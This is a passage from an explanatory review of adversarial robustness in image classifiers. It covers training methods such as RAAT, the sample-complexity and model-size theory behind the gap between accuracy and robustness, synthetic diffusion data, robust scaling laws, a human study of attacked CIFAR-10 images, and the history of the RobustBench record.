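Suppose the true probability that an image shows a cat falls from 0.9 at the original image to 0.7 at the edge of the ball. The usual definition penalises a model that predicts 0.7 at the edge, whereas SCORE penalises one that still predicts 0.9. A model that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero and the lowest possible clean error, so robustness and accuracy no longer conflict.

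But the new definition leaves out some of what people want from robustness. In the distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues, the true class probabilities reverse when an attacker shifts the weak features. A model that reported them correctly would have a SCORE of zero and nearly perfect clean accuracy, yet the attacker could change almost every prediction. This is acceptable if the altered input really belongs to the other class, but it is little use to someone whose system has to recognise a stop sign after an attacker has tampered with its pixels.

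The training data also don't include the true probabilities at perturbed inputs, so an algorithm has to approximate SCORE. In experiments, replacing the usual measure of difference between probabilities with squared error reduced the trade-off but didn't remove it. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* attributes the remaining trade-off to limited training data.

### Recent attempts to narrow the gap

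Several newer methods change how adversarial training treats difficult images. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared the logits of clean and attacked images in an adversarially trained network. The logits changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. Earlier work had assumed that the network had not learned the successfully attacked images well enough, but Wang and Liu conclude that it had learned them too well. They argue that training treats the perturbation as noise to ignore, when it could help place the decision boundary.

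A simpler explanation is that images the network classifies with little confidence start close to the decision boundary, so a small change in the logits is enough to change their predicted class. That would produce the same pattern without excessive learning.

Wang and Liu's method, RPAT, adds a penalty that encourages the network's internal response to change in proportion to the perturbation, so that half the perturbation causes half the change. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *Robust Alignment*. They first experimented on images that an adversarially trained network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual radius. Reducing the training perturbations on these images hardly affected robust accuracy and could improve clean accuracy, whereas reducing them on the remaining images greatly reduced robustness.

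They attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between changes in the input and changes in the network's internal representation. The experiment doesn't establish this cause, because wasted effort could also explain the result. A network that fails on an image at a tenth of the radius is far from withstanding the full radius, so training on that image at full strength may achieve little. Whatever the cause, the experiment supports a useful change to training.

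Their method, RAAT, uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for images near the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and attacks both. It trains the network so that its prediction for a blend of the two attacked copies matches the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. If the network gives the unattacked copies probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 for "cat", it should give an equal blend of the attacked copies 0.7.

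These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains for consistent predictions on attacked copies of the same image. Wang, Ye and colleagues built the variant RAAT# on ReBAT, an older method.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18, Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| ResNet-18, RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
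| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| WideResNet-28-10, RAAT | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| PreActResNet-18, ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| PreActResNet-18, RPAT | 82.27% | 50.75% |
| PreActResNet-18, RAAT# | 82.76% | 51.65% |

RAAT improves on PGD training by about a point or less on each measure. On ResNet-18, its lead over Cons-AT is under 0.3 points on both, which is roughly the variation between training runs. The WideResNet result is more useful, because RAAT nearly matches the robust accuracy of TRADES and its clean accuracy is 2.2 points higher.

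Wang, Ye and colleagues say that their methods achieve the best performance on clean accuracy and under different attacks, but this claim combines the best scores of two variants. RAAT has the better clean accuracy, while RAAT++, which uses a different loss, usually does better under PGD attacks but loses several points of clean accuracy. With the wide network, even RAAT's clean accuracy is below the best baseline's, by 1.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 points on Tiny ImageNet.

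They also rank methods by the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, RAAT's average of 42.09 is higher than those of nine earlier methods. But RAAT beats only three of them on both measures, and each of the other six does better than RAAT on one. For example, MAIL has 60.7% clean accuracy compared with RAAT's 58.5%, and ADR has 26.4% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with RAAT's 25.7%. Of the nine, MAIL, HAT and ADR share the Pareto front with RAAT, and an engineer with a fixed minimum for one of the measures might prefer one of them.

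The PreActResNet-18 results are the best evidence of progress, because all three methods share much the same training framework. RAAT# beats RPAT by 0.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 points under AutoAttack, while RPAT had improved on ReBAT by 0.2 points or less. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a very similar network, reaches about 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 12 points more than RAAT#. AutoAttack still defeats RAAT# on nearly half of the test images.

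## Data, model size and computation

Larger training sets, larger networks and more computation have gained far more than the changes to adversarial training described in the previous section, which gained about a point on CIFAR-10.

### Why robustness can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that one example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier for a task, even when learning a robust one takes many. In their model, the inputs of each class are normally distributed around a centre, and the two classes' centres are mirror images of each other. The learner must estimate the centres from labelled examples.

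Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates. In the positive class, each coordinate has a mean of +1 or −1, in a pattern the learner doesn't know. In the negative class, all the signs are reversed. Each coordinate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, so it matches the sign of its mean only 58% of the time.

The simplest learner takes one labelled example, reverses the signs of its values if its label is negative, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new positive input, the classifier's score has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600. The classifier therefore mislabels fewer than one input in 10,000.

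But its weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1. An L-infinity attacker with a radius of 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 20,000, using the formula from the earlier worked example. Robust accuracy is therefore almost zero. Averaging several examples cancels much of the noise and keeps the pattern. With four examples, the average size of the weights falls to 2.2 and robust accuracy is about 29%. With ten, the average size is 1.5 and robust accuracy is above 99%.

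If the inputs have a million coordinates and the noise is 3.2 times as large, one example still gives almost perfect clean accuracy, but reducing the noise in the weights to the same level takes 100 examples instead of ten. The number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

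How many more examples robustness requires than accuracy depends on the data distribution. In the second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each coordinate needs no more examples for robustness than for accuracy, as in Nakkiran's example. Photographs match neither model. The theorem shows that a shortage of data can cause poor robustness, but not how much of the poor robustness on CIFAR-10 comes from that shortage.

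### Unlabelled and synthetic images

The extra examples don't need human labels. In the example above, a classifier trained on one input could label ten more almost perfectly, and averaging those would give a robust classifier. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* and applied robust self-training to CIFAR-10, using 500,000 unlabelled photographs from a larger collection. RobustBench lists their network at 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES without the extra photographs.

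Later groups replaced the photographs with synthetic images from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. The table gives RobustBench's results for five networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
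| Real photographs with machine-made labels | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, newer diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two networks give the fairest comparison because both come from a single 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues. The extra photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.8. The training recipes also changed between the other rows, which may account for some of the differences in accuracy.

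*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) trained the last network with half as many synthetic images as the network in the row above. The images came from a better diffusion model, however, and both accuracies were about 4.5 points higher. The quality of synthetic images therefore seems to matter at least as much as their number.

These diffusion models learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and RobustBench doesn't count their output as extra data. All their information about cats or trucks comes from those images and the design of the diffusion model. The gains therefore suggest that ordinary adversarial training fails to use much of the information in its training set. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains when adversarial training uses the diffusion model's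 internal representations as well as its images.

More data also helps certified training, with diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with a known limit on how fast their outputs can change, reports that generated images have raised certified accuracy by up to eight points. It also cites Prach and Lampert's measurement on CIFAR-10, where each doubling of the training set added about five points. At that rate, a 20-point gain would take 16 times as many images, and a 40-point gain 256 times as many.

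### How large a network has to be

A network needs roughly n parameters to fit n training labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes many more, about n × d, where d is the number of input coordinates. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the L2 size of the change in the input that causes it. A small L means that small perturbations can't move the output far. For a network with p parameters, and apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the law is

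L ≥ √(nd/p)

In high dimensions, the values of a fixed smooth function at random inputs lie very close to their average, typically within about L/√d. To fit noisy labels, the function must be well away from that average, in the right direction, at each of the n inputs. A function chosen without seeing the labels does this with probability about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent about e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law above.

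The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise, and the network fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow.
- The inputs come from a distribution, or a mixture of a moderate number of them, on which smooth functions cluster around their average in this way. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on a sphere qualify.
- The network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't astronomically large. Without this condition, a single parameter with enough digits could store every label.

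CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so n × d is about 154 million. If the constants are ignored, a network with 50,000 parameters needs an L of at least 55 to fit the labels. This lower bound falls to about 3.7 for a ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, and to 1 at 154 million parameters.

The true requirement may be much lower than these rough figures, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and photographs therefore vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The law also gives only a necessary condition, so a model can meet it without being robust. WideResNet-70-16 has more than 154 million parameters, but its robust accuracy without extra images was only 57.14%.

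The law applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels. A network that sees each training image once or twice has little opportunity to memorise it, so the law does not imply that a network trained on 300 million synthetic images needs nearly a trillion parameters, although n × d is that large.

Larger networks have reached higher robust accuracy in experiments. RobustBench lists three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with the same 100 million synthetic images. Robust accuracy was 58.50% for a PreActResNet-18, 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million parameters, and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16. Clean accuracy rose by only 1.4 points from the smallest network to the largest.

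*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found a similar pattern outside adversarial training. Across 36 vision models, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the success rate of attacks by 13.4% on average, while a tenfold increase in data reduced it by 3.2%. But the tests used random perturbations, masks, natural corruptions and other changes that don't use the model's gradients, so they measured something closer to natural robustness than to worst-case accuracy. Some models trained on carefully selected images beat others trained on much larger collections.

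### The computation in one update

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the arithmetic operations in one update of adversarial training, using one forward pass through the network as the unit. An ordinary update takes three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, because the backward pass calculates gradients for both the activations and the weights.

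Each attack step takes two units instead of three, because the attack needs the gradient for the pixels but not for the weights. With TRADES and a ten-step attack, the total is:

| Stage | Units |
|---|---|
| Predictions on the clean images, for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| Ten attack steps | 20 |
| Forward passes on clean and attacked images for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both | 4 |
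| Total | 27 |

That is nine times an ordinary update. Plain adversarial training skips the clean images, so it takes 23 units by the same count, or just under eight times an ordinary update. Measured times can be somewhat longer. In PRBench's tests, the factor was ten.

The attack used in training multiplies the computation needed for a larger network or dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues found that their training runs took about 7,822 operations per parameter per image, while the usual estimate for a language model is 6 per parameter per token. The attack accounts for a factor of nine, and most of the rest comes from convolution, which uses each weight at many positions in the image. At this rate, training a network of 316 million parameters on 100 million images takes about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

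### Scaling laws for robust training

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether a lack of scale explained why CIFAR-10 remained unsolved. In more than 230 runs, they trained eight WideResNets (6 million to 316 million parameters) on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Every run used TRADES with a ten-step attack, and the networks saw almost every image only once.

They also varied image quality by using different generators and numbers of denoising steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a trained network's representations of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics are identical. Their seven generators had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

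Their main formula predicts the loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the FID:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + FID)ᶜ/Dᵇ + E(1 + FID)ᵉ

The other letters are constants that they fitted to 40 runs on their best images, except for the two quality exponents, which they fitted to runs on three other datasets. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third doesn't depend on either, so it is the lowest loss that scale can reach with images of a given quality. The formula then predicted the losses on two further datasets accurately but fitted the worst images poorly, so they developed a more complex version for those.

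For an FID of 1.76 and a budget of 10²⁵ operations, the main formula predicts a loss of 0.61. Unlimited computation would lower the loss to 0.56, while perfect images with the same budget would lower it to 0.53. The more complex formula predicts losses of 0.55 and 0.56 for these two cases, so the benefits are about equal. Under both formulas, better generators could reduce the loss about as much as any amount of additional computation.

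Image quality also affects how to divide computation between network size and dataset size. With good images, 100 times as much computation should go into a network about 13 times as large and a dataset about 7 times as large. With the worst images, the network should be 29 times as large and the dataset only 3.5 times as large, because the network learns little from additional bad images.

According to the fitted laws, Wang, Pang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a WideResNet-82-8 with the same amount of computation. It has 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as the earlier network. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network, and clean accuracy was almost the same. This is good evidence that the laws are reliable near the range of the data used to fit them.

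A WideResNet-94-16 trained with a larger budget reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its 500 million training images included one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones, which were drawn from a set of 300 million different images. Training took more than 10²¹ operations.

The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors then available.

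That estimate extends the curve about a billionfold beyond the largest run, so a small error in the fitted exponents would change the estimate by several orders of magnitude. The plateau is also uncertain, since the two formulas put the lowest possible loss at 0.48 and 0.52. The estimate assumes WideResNets and TRADES training. It is a strong argument against relying on scale alone, as Bartoldson and colleagues conclude, but it doesn't limit what a different training method could achieve.

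Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler law. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training, with either no synthetic images or a million. The best robust accuracy for a given amount of computation followed

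robust accuracy = C × (operations)^0.01

Ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Raising 60% to 71% would take about 20 million times as much. Networks trained on more and better images have passed 71% with a tiny fraction of that computation, so the law describes the recipes that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, not robust training in general. They also noticed that accuracy rose faster with computation when they added synthetic images.

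They also failed to reproduce a published result. With what they believed was the same setup, they reached 59.92% robust accuracy, while the original paper had reported 63.58%. The 3.7-point difference is larger than many of the improvements claimed for new training methods. The two scaling studies cover only CIFAR-10 and aren't fully independent, because Kailkhura worked on both.

### Whether people can classify the attacked images

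A ceiling of 90% would make sense if some attacks change what an image shows. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, rating each classification as low or high confidence. The three people then classified the originals.

On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly 25% less than for the originals. If they had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

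Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or one person did with high confidence. The remaining 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. For example, one attacked image of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. In the others, the object had become too unclear to identify.

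The commonly quoted figure of about a tenth is the average human error, 9.5%, which overstates the effect of the attack. Some of these small, blurry photographs are hard to recognise even without an attack, and the results on the originals suggest that about a third of the human errors would have happened anyway. The 7.3% figure is a better estimate of the share that the attack spoiled, but it depends on only four classifiers, and the three people knew what the study was about.

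The study probably also overestimates human robustness in one respect. AutoAttack altered these images to fool a network, and an attack designed to fool people might fool them more often.

Changes of up to 8 brightness levels rarely alter what a photograph shows, but these results suggest that they do so often enough to matter when a network's robust accuracy is already 74%. A network that gave all 727 invalid images their original labels would show the excessive invariance described in the previous section. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed those images, their network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The network is about 17 points behind people with or without the invalid images, so these images explain little of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend attacks that keep the original object recognisable, but people currently have to look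 at the images to choose which to remove.

### The CIFAR-10 record

At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' network, which scores 44.04% on RobustBench. Carmon and colleagues reached 59.53% in 2019 by adding unlabelled photographs to the training data, and a larger network trained with similar photographs reached 65.87% in 2020. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023 with synthetic images. In the same year, Peng and colleagues reached 71.07% by changing the design of the WideResNet.

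The best verified result is still Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% from 2024. It ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Lipschitz Thinking* described it as the state of the art in October 2026. They used TRADES, a seven-year-old training loss, to train a larger network on 300 million synthetic images, with a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

Two higher scores, both for networks modified with MeanSparse, fell under an attack adapted to the modification. MeanSparse removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. With it, Bartoldson and colleagues' network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. But the operation gives attackers poor gradients, and an attack that used a smooth approximation of it lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. The score for Peng and colleagues' network with MeanSparse fell similarly, from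 72.08% to 68.94%.

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% robust accuracy for a network of coupled oscillating units trained without adversarial examples. The oscillators start in random states, which makes the network ineligible for RobustBench, so they used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. They also tested the network on adversarial images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, without access to the defended network, and accuracy fell to 70.59%. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 70.6%, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may reduce it further. If the result holds even approximately under such attacks, it would still be remarkable for a network without adversarial training.

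Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, from 87.14% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 93.68% for the record holder. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points in clean accuracy. The ordinary WideResNets in that comparison have about 95% to 96% clean accuracy, so the record holder loses only about two points. This supports the view that much of the usual loss comes from too little data or poor use of it. The comparison somewhat understates the loss from robust training, because the ordinary networks were trained without synthetic images and the best ordinary classifier of any design reaches 99.5%.
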